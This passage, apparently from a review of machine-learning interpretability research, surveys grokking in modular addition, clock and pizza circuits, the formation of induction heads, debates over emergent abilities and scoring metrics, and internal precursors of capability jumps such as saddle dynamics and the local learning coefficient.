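The evidence for semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling test accuracy, is less clear. Under the theory, it can occur near the critical size but does not have to. In the simplified model, the penalty for a score of *w* is proportional to w^(2/κ), where κ plays the role of the number of layers. Dividing the score equally between two equally efficient circuits multiplies the penalty by 2^(1 − 2/κ), compared with using one. This halves the penalty at κ = 1, which favours a mixture, but raises it by 26% at κ = 3, which favours a single circuit.

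Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly semi-grokked, one ending at 83% test accuracy. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. The researchers guess that many of the semi-grokked runs would also have generalised fully with more training, so some may be slow cases of ordinary grokking.

The biggest gap in the theory is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' division run. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without some form of regularisation, but dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. They do not explain why the general circuit is slower to learn, or why the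 delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking by the overall size of the weights. They argue that training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, while test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly but generalise only after the weights have shrunk. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues consider this compatible with their theory, since large starting weights can slow the development of the general circuit, but they expect a different cause in modular addition.

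### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues found versions of the same algorithm in every network that generalised after training with weight decay. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the architecture can produce a different algorithm. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 59 with its attention weights fixed at a constant, which removed its easiest way of multiplying.

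The network still placed the numbers on circles, but it took the average of the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. The network then has to double the angle. It can do this approximately using |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which needs only absolute values, and ReLU neurons compute those easily. The result is

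score(c) = Σₖ |cos(πk(a − b)/P)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, because the midpoints for each answer fall in two opposite slices of the circle. They call the earlier algorithm the clock. Both algorithms give the right answer for 5 + 4 modulo 7 with frequencies 1 to 3.

| Answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 3.00 | 1.75 |
| 1 or 3 | −0.50 | 0.22 |
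| 0 or 4 | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.50 | −0.47 |

For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, the pizza algorithm's score for 2 rises to 3, while the clock algorithm's is unchanged. The pizza algorithm is least reliable for numbers on opposite sides of a circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are different. The network uses several circles, which reduces this problem. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

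When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the network's scores. The clock formula explained 75.4%, which might have seemed like reasonable support if the pizza formula had been unknown. Restricted loss could also be misleading, because a pizza network could have a low restricted loss without using the clock. Keeping only the waves in a + b amounts to replacing the pizza formula's extra factor with its average, about 0.64, which leaves the clock formula.

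Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention weights between constant and fully learned. Among the networks that used circles, the algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the learned share of the weights grew, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. As in the toy models of superposition, this transition is between networks that have finished training. Some networks may combine the two algorithms.

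Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed the test for circles. The test was strict, so some of the others may have come close. But some arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. The clock circuit is a good explanation of the networks in which Nanda and colleagues found it, but another network may add accurately without using it. These results affect the competition theory less, because it requires a general circuit that is efficient and slow to learn, but not a particular algorithm.

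### Differences from language-model pretraining

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on about 3,800 pairs of numbers, thousands of times each. Language models are pretrained on a large body of text, most of which they process about once, so they have much less opportunity to memorise first and generalise later. Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by training networks to add five-digit numbers. The training and test losses fell together when every step used new random sums, but generalisation was delayed again when the training set had only 700 examples.

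The loss on new sums still fell in several abrupt steps as the network learned the different digits of the answer, so abrupt learning does not require memorisation. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the parts of a circuit are of little use without one another, so improving one part barely lowers the loss at first. As each part improves, the others become more useful and all of them develop faster.

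A simple calculation shows how a circuit's growth can look sudden. Suppose the circuit's strength is the product of two parts that both start at 0.01, and each part grows at a rate equal to the size of the other. Both then grow as 0.01eᵗ, and the product reaches 1 at *t* = 4.6. One unit of time earlier it was 0.14, so most of the growth comes in the last fifth of the period.

Weight decay is also usually weaker in pretraining, where a common setting is 0.1, compared with 1 in Nanda and colleagues' main run. Varma and colleagues point to another difference. Their theory requires one cluster of fast, inefficient circuits and another of slow, efficient ones, with nothing in between. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, which probably vary widely in speed and efficiency. Efficiency is also harder to define in a language model, because no single circuit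 predicts all the training text correctly.

The definition of grokking has to change for language model pretraining. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that developers train a model to predict text but evaluate it on other tasks, so comparing training accuracy with test accuracy no longer makes sense. The loss may also level off before the model reaches the later part of its training data. A low loss on unseen text cannot come from repeated exposure to it, so it is not memorisation in the sense of Power and colleagues.

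Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for a similar delay in how language models learn grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ grammatically in one way, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". In each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the contrast and the context needed to judge it. Exposure to these phrases in the training text replaced the usual split between training and test data. They found delayed generalisation in all five grammatical phenomena they report. Directions in activation space that represent grammatical concepts also became better predictors of whether a sentence is acceptable.

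This is evidence of a similar delay, but not of the same mechanism. A direction that predicts acceptability shows that the information is present, while the evidence for the modular addition circuit comes from a known algorithm and ablations. The grammatical directions also occupied more dimensions after generalisation, whereas the addition network's weights became concentrated on a few frequencies during clean-up. These measurements are not directly comparable, but the difference is a reason not to assume that grammar learning goes through the same three stages.

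## The sudden formation of induction heads

Like the modular addition networks, language models change abruptly during training. Early in pretraining they form induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

Suppose a prompt contains the tokens A B C A B and the model has to predict the next one. An induction head favours C, because C followed B last time. It relies on a second head in an earlier layer:

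1. The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into the stream. The third position, which holds C, now also carries the information that B came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, B, with the "came before" information at every earlier position. Its query matches the key at the third position, so it attends there.
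3. The induction head copies C from the third position to the current one, which raises C's score.

The circuit works for any tokens because it compares tokens instead of looking up a stored sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention weight it gives to that token. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.01.

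Heads can meet this definition by different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first B and the induction head attends to the token right after that position.

### A bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning by following 34 transformers, with up to 13 billion parameters, through training. They define in-context learning as using earlier tokens to predict later ones better, and they measure it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

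In models with at least two layers, this difference in loss was below 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (about 1 to 3 billion in the small models) and then stayed there. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so a difference of 0.4 corresponds to a typical probability about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump where the loss briefly fell faster. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

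The models' predictions changed as expected if they were copying earlier text. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, they became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
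|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The strongest causal evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In models with MLPs, some of it may come from heads and MLPs in combination, so removing a head is a less reliable way to measure its contribution. The full-scale models were not ablated, and each had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, so changes that happened at somewhat different times could look simultaneous.

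Induction heads and the improvement might also have a common cause. A model might first learn to combine heads in different layers during this window. Other mechanisms that need this ability would then form alongside induction heads and could account for some of the improvement.

### Smeared keys

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, a first-layer key describes the token at its own position, so it cannot show which token came before. They replaced each key with a blend:

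new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of *s*, between 0 and 1. When *s* is near 0, the key at C describes B, which is the information the previous-token head would have supplied. A single layer is then enough for an induction head.

A one-layer model with these "smeared keys" acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. A two-layer model with smeared keys went through the transition earlier than an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys. The published results cover only these two depths.

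The smeared-key experiment gives stronger evidence than ablating a head in a finished model. Barez and colleagues point out that such an ablation shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation produced the ability. Other parts of the model may have come to depend on the head during training. Smearing the keys changed whether and when the circuit could form, and in-context learning changed with it. The one-layer result also counts against the common-cause explanation, since that model has no second layer of heads to combine with the first. But smeared keys could help other mechanisms too, and the experiment shows little about what else large models use for in-context learning.

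### Three parts that depend on one another

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why the change is abrupt. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on prompts containing two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the model had to give. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model could not succeed by memorising them. Accuracy stayed at about 50% at first, as the model guessed between the two labels in the prompt, and then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

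Several of the eight heads in the second layer became strong induction heads, and their contributions were additive. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference. Standard ablations can therefore make a useful head look unimportant when other heads perform the same function.

Networks with only one working head in the second layer also learned abruptly, though somewhat later, so the adding up does not explain the jump. Singh and colleagues attribute it to three parts of the circuit: the previous-token step, the matching step and the copying step. They tested this by "clamping", which means fixing a part's activations at the right values throughout training while the network learns the rest. When they supplied the previous-token step, the transition was still abrupt but took about 75,000 training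 steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied two parts and left the network to learn only the third, it learned copying smoothly and matching almost smoothly.

The effects of the three parts roughly multiply, which makes the change sharper than in the earlier example with two. Suppose each part grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. Starting from 0.01, each part follows 1/(100 − *t*), and their product reaches 1 at *t* = 99. After nine-tenths of that time, the product is still below 0.001. With two parts, it would be about 0.4 after nine-tenths of the time they take to reach 1.

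Clamping also showed why some data delayed the jump. The network learned matching more slowly when the data had more kinds of character, and learned copying more slowly when there were more labels. These are causal results about training, which progress measures alone cannot provide, but they come from a very small network and an artificial task.

### Repetition in the prompt

The length of the prompt matters as well. A head that needs to focus on one token out of *T* starts by spreading its attention almost evenly, so the relevant token gets a weight of about 1/*T* and hardly affects the output. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a simplified model of this problem. The weights that process the attended token have to improve before the attention has anything to learn from, and after that each speeds up the other. Leaving out a logarithmic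 factor, the wait before the loss drops is proportional to

T√d / B

where *d* is the length of each token's vector and *B* is the number of times the relevant token appears in the prompt. Doubling the repetitions therefore halves the wait.

Researchers tested the idea in small transformers on associative recall. In this task, a prompt lists pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the model must give the second. An induction head solves this task. The wait before one formed grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made the wait nearly five times as long. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) derives similar, quadratic growth for a simplified model.

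Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition in training shortened the wait before induction heads formed, by a factor of up to four when the queried token recurred within a prompt and up to two when a few tokens were queried more often across prompts. They measured both effects on test prompts without repetition. Too much repetition led the model to learn shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent answer in the prompt, which fail on those test prompts.

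### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for regularities in models trained on natural text. From 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, they obtained

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

*U* is the number of weight updates before induction heads start to form, *B* is the batch size (the number of sequences per update), and *C* is the length of each sequence in tokens. Model size did not significantly affect *U*. For the batch size of 1,024 and length of 2,048 used to train the Pythia models, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the batch size lowers the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%.

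When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four-fifths of the models, it explained 77 to 93% of the variation in timing among the rest. The formula uses only settings chosen before training, but it may not carry over to other training set-ups. The small models of Olsson and colleagues processed about a million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192. For those settings the formula predicts the transition at about 0.4 billion tokens, but it came at about 1 to 3 billion, possibly because the learning rate rose slowly over the first 1.5 billion tokens. The sequences were also four times as long as the longest ones used to fit the formula.

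The role of repetition is less clear in natural text than in the recall task. Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch size and sequence length fixed and varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. With more repetition, induction heads developed faster once they had started to form, and they ended up stronger. They also tended to start forming earlier (a correlation of −0.64), but this trend was not statistically significant. A larger set of runs might have shown an effect.

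They also trained 60 models on artificial text to separate the effects of how often a token A recurs and how reliably the same token B follows it. Reliability mattered more. In texts with the same number of repeated pairs, induction heads formed when A recurred at 10% of positions and B followed 90% of the time, but not when these percentages were swapped.

No special batch of data seems to trigger the change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples that most influenced induction heads were spread evenly through training. The heads continued to develop when researchers masked 95% of the samples in the window where they normally emerge. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that when researchers reset the weights of heads with high prefix-matching scores during training, the model formed more induction heads than it otherwise would have. Some models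 trained with a penalty on prefix matching still learned to copy, using a different attention pattern. Ordinary text evidently provides a strong and steady training signal for copying, whichever heads do it.

The formula predicts when a known circuit will form, so researchers can't use it to anticipate circuits they haven't discovered. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence for early-warning signals inside models is retrospective.

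### The share of in-context learning in larger models

Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that do more than copy. One attends to the matching word in a translation of the same sentence. Another attends mostly to earlier lines that follow the same pattern as the current one, such as a month followed by a fruit, even when the words differ. These examples don't show how much of a model's in-context learning depends on induction heads.

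*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head writes a vector that represents the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding that vector to the activations can make a model do the task without examples in the prompt. The two kinds of head are mostly distinct, but heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated the top induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse.

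One test used few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives ten worked examples and a new case. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads lowered it a lot. On the loss-based measure of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from two different meanings of "in-context learning". Copying probably helps more with ordinary text, where names and phrases recur, than with a new case whose answer is not in the prompt.

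The effect of removing induction heads also depends on the task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads of other kinds had little effect, but this control does not show how much of the damage came from induction heads that also carry function vectors.

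The results of ablating a single head are harder to interpret. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the top induction head significantly impaired copying in three models but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 models. That could mean that GPT-2 relies less on induction heads or, as in the networks of Singh and colleagues, that other heads perform the same function. Removing the MLP in the same layer impaired copying as much or more, so even copying does not depend on attention alone.

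Suppressing copying does not by itself produce other kinds of in-context learning. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), a 360-million-parameter model had to compose an answer but favoured one it could copy from the prompt. When the researchers trained ten of the heads responsible for the copying to stop attending to that answer, the model still never produced the correct one.

None of these ablations covers a model above 7 billion parameters, so we don't know how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning in the largest models. Induction heads may also affect how other mechanisms develop. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training, but no heads changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction makes the function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Testing this would require preventing induction heads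 from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear, which may be difficult because models can learn to copy in other ways.

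## Capability jumps in larger language models

Induction heads form abruptly at one stage of a training run. Many of the best-known jumps in language models appear instead when researchers compare finished models of different sizes and find an ability only in the larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot of test score against training compute, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

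On short arithmetic problems, such as three-digit addition, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 stayed at chance even at 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. But Google's PaLM later rose above chance without a major change of architecture, when it grew from 62 to 540 billion parameters with about ten times the compute.

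Wei and colleagues add that these thresholds are not fixed, since better training data can lower them.

### Smooth improvement scored as a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long and the test uses exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

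| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When per-token accuracy is 50%, exact-match accuracy is only 0.1%. A model would then score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, even though it gets half the tokens right.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*. With positive constants *a* and *c*, the exact-match score on an answer of *L* tokens is

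exp(−L (N/c)^(−a))

A model answering with L tokens gets the same score as a model smaller by a factor of L^(1/a) answering with one token. If *a* is 0.5, for example, a model answering with ten tokens scores the same as a model a hundred times smaller answering with one. On a logarithmic axis of model size, a longer answer therefore moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. The ability looks more abrupt because more of the tested models fall on the flat part of the curve near zero.

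Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether such jumps depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. But they tested only four model sizes, none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so they could have missed a jump in that range.

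"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claims used one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests used those metrics. Rescoring the same answers was a better check. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the predicted probabilities.

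Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought the metric only partly explained the jumps, in part because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where no long answer has to be exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading also has a threshold. The model gets no credit until the correct option is more likely than every wrong one, even if the correct option's probability has been rising steadily.

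This reply explains how a score can jump without a jump in the model, but it does not rule out jumps in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities may be genuinely emergent. A threshold metric may also be right for some purposes, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant. The choice of metric matters more for interpretability, because if the probabilities of the correct tokens improve smoothly, a jump in the score gives researchers no reason to expect a sudden change inside the model.

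### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. An ability that seems to require a large model may therefore only require a low loss, which a smaller model can reach with more training.

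On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. To check whether the metric caused this threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained with both.

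A model can improve its Brier score, where lower is better, by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. If it instead gives each option a probability of 0.25, it scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, half the error. The Brier score in the experiment did fall before the threshold, but Du and colleagues found that it was still no better than guessing.

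These results are good evidence of a threshold on the exam questions, but not of a sudden leap, because performance climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. Du and colleagues did not repeat the continuous test on the word problems. The multiple-choice format is unlikely to fully explain the threshold, because a reading-comprehension test with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the exam questions are harder. The 2.2 figure depends on their training text and tokeniser, so it cannot be used as a threshold for other models.

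A fixed limit on what an architecture can compute could also produce a threshold. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem with several sequential steps may need at least a proportional number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task of this kind, in which each level of difficulty requires a minimum number of layers. The paper presents the task as a strong counterexample to the claim that emergence is a mirage, and it does show that a transformer can be too shallow for a task whatever metric is used. It is unclear whether GPT-3's jumps in arithmetic had this cause, because nobody has shown that its smaller models had too few layers.

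### Jumps hidden in the total loss

A smooth fall in total loss can also mislead, because it can hide many abrupt changes. If a model learned a thousand skills suddenly but at different times, and each lowered the loss by the same amount, each drop would be only a thousandth of the total. Barez and colleagues describe a similar theory by Michaud and colleagues, in which models learn discrete skills at different times because some are more common in the training text than others.

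The most direct evidence comes from the loss on individual tokens. Barez and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues (2024) tracked this loss for a million tokens of unseen text across five training runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly, at consistent points across the runs. Models also learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones.

Even one token can depend on several skills. For example, to write the tens digit of 47 + 38, a model has to add 4 and 3 and also carry a 1. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to separate such skills with a method called POLCA. Let θₜ be the weights at checkpoint *t*, and let *b* be a direction of length 1 in the space of all weights. To a first approximation, the change in the loss on example *x* due to movement along *b* is

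(b · ∇L(x; θₜ)) (b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ))

The first factor is how steeply the example's loss changes along *b*, and the second is how far training moved the weights in that direction. POLCA adds a correction for curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions in which the loss has the sharpest curvature at successive checkpoints. They then add up the changes in each example's loss along each direction and group the examples whose resulting curves have similar shapes.

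They first trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Grouping output digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly sorted them by position in the answer, but only 51% of the digits in the group with the most carries involved one, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups often matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

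The abrupt changes appear in the loss attributed to one direction. The ordinary loss on the same examples can remain smooth, so they are not necessarily jumps in what the model can do. Two of the reported measures also favour the method. First, Kangaslahti and colleagues locate a breakthrough where a curve accelerates most, but every curve has such a point. They classify the breakthrough as hidden if it comes after the total loss has levelled off, as it did for 36% of the POLCA groups in the arithmetic model, which tests when a change happened more than how abrupt it was. Second, POLCA groups the examples separately for every direction, so it produces more groups, and a very pure one is more likely to appear by chance. The carrying result is still impressive, but the evidence that the method can separate skills is stronger than the evidence for sudden learning.

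In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for a jump in the text a model writes. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. During training, they tracked the word length, the number of correct and incorrect words, and the vocabulary variety in the model's output. They also compared word counts with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Several measures changed together early in training, when the model began to write words instead of random fragments, but the loss curves showed no visible transition.

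Hong and Hong present this as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues, because the new measures do not depend on a task scored as pass or fail. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, which is exact match again. If accuracy per letter rises from 80% to 95%, the share of correct five-letter words rises from 33% to 77%. The measures also cover only the model's output, so they cannot show whether anything inside it reorganised. A single tiny model that learns to spell is weak evidence about abilities such as multi-step reasoning in large models.

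### Internal changes that come before behaviour

In grokking, a circuit can grow for a long time before accuracy changes. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a similar order of events in BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They measured whether individual attention heads attend from one word to a grammatically related one, such as from a verb to its object, a pattern they call syntactic attention structure.

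The structure appeared in a brief window, as the loss began to fall steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling, BERT became much better at choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs that differ in one detail. Both changes still appeared when Chen and colleagues used continuous metrics, and when they plotted the results against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps.

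To test whether the attention pattern was needed, they trained other copies of BERT with the loss

L = L_BERT + μ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the sum covers pairs of grammatically related words and γ is the largest attention weight between the two. A positive μ penalises the pattern and a negative one rewards it. With the penalty in place throughout training, the later improvement in grammar did not happen. Like the smeared keys in the induction-head experiments, the penalty tests whether the formation of a mechanism matters.

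However, the penalty discourages every head from attending to related words for any reason, and it also made the model worse overall, so some of the damage to grammar may come from losing other uses of attention. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation, across training runs with different random seeds, between how strong the attention pattern was and how capable the model became. A model may need some of the pattern without benefiting from more. Copies rewarded for the pattern throughout training improved faster at first but ended up worse. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model for a while, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the pattern competes with another useful strategy early in training.

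Something similar may happen when models learn facts. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues, separate from their work on sparse attention, in which models' factual knowledge stopped improving for a time. During this plateau, the models formed attention-based circuits for recalling facts, and their performance then improved rapidly.

### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics

In one theory, learning comes in steps because of saddle points, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Training slows near a saddle point, speeds up as the weights move away, and may slow again near another.

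A network with two weights and no nonlinear function is enough to show this. Suppose it multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the correct overall multiplier is *s*. The loss is (s − ab)²/2, which has a saddle point at a = b = 0. If both weights start at the same small value and follow the slope downhill, their product u = ab grows as

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because the product *u* is small, and it stops once *u* reaches *s*. If both weights start at 0.001 and *s* is 1, *u* reaches half its final value at *t* = 6.9, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes only 2.2 units of time. Smaller starting weights delay the rise but don't change how long it takes.

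If the network also has to learn a second, independent pattern with *s* = 0.5, that pattern reaches its halfway point at *t* = 13.1. The total loss starts at 0.625, drops to about 0.125 around *t* = 7, levels off, and drops again around *t* = 13. On the plateau, the weights are near a second saddle point, where the network has learned the stronger pattern but not the weaker one.

Barez and colleagues trace the theory to work on deep linear networks by Saxe and colleagues, and report similar sequences from simple to complex functions in other networks. The theory explains why steps can occur without a sudden change in the data or training procedure. It also explains why the steps might be invisible in a language model, which has to learn so many patterns that their steps would overlap. The theory's connection with the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers is not yet fully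 established.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, focuses on how many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well. Let θ* be a set of weights at a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

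V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. In a network with two weights, *x* and *y*, three possible shapes of the loss near a minimum at zero give the following values.

| Loss | λ | Reduction in volume when ε falls by a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 10,000 |
| x² | 1/2 | 100 |
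| x⁴ | 1/4 | 10 |

All three networks have two weights, but the last is the simplest by this coefficient. The coefficient therefore measures a solution's effective complexity better than the number of weights does.

The theory predicts jumps because low loss and low complexity can conflict. A Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings of the weights by how well they fit *n* examples, favours the region with the lowest value of roughly

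nL + λ ln n

where *L* is the loss per example. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is 20 higher. The learner favours the simple solution until *n* is about 20,000, when 0.01*n* overtakes 20 ln *n*, and then switches. The calculation concerns the number of examples, however, while a language model follows the slope of its loss over time. Applying it to a training run requires the further assumption that training behaves somewhat like this learner.

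Researchers estimate the coefficient by making random, loss-guided changes to the weights around a checkpoint. Barez and colleagues report that Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated it throughout the training of transformers, and that its curve changed when known events occurred, such as the formation of specialised attention heads. Another group estimated the coefficient separately for each head in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, and found that heads with similar roles had similar curves. Heads with high values tended to memorise common sequences of tokens, including sequences with gaps, while those with low values tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets.

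The second experiment also led researchers to a circuit for these gapped sequences that nobody had described, which makes it more useful than a match with events they already knew about. But the estimates take a lot of computation, and researchers have so far tried the separate estimates for heads only on toy models.

### Looking back and forecasting

As with induction heads, the evidence for these internal precursors is mostly retrospective. Chen and colleagues chose an attention pattern that earlier research had found in finished models. Kangaslahti and colleagues took their directions from checkpoints across the whole training run. Researchers have also matched changes in the local learning coefficient to training events once the run was over, and Barez and colleagues report no case of it predicting a transition in advance.

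Studies that start from a new ability and look back for an earlier internal change don't measure false alarms. Suppose an internal quantity jumps 20 times during a training run, and two of the jumps come just before a new ability appears. A researcher looking back from the two abilities will find a warning for each, but treating every jump as a warning would have produced 18 false alarms. A fair test would fix the quantity and the alarm threshold before the run, then count both missed abilities and false alarms.

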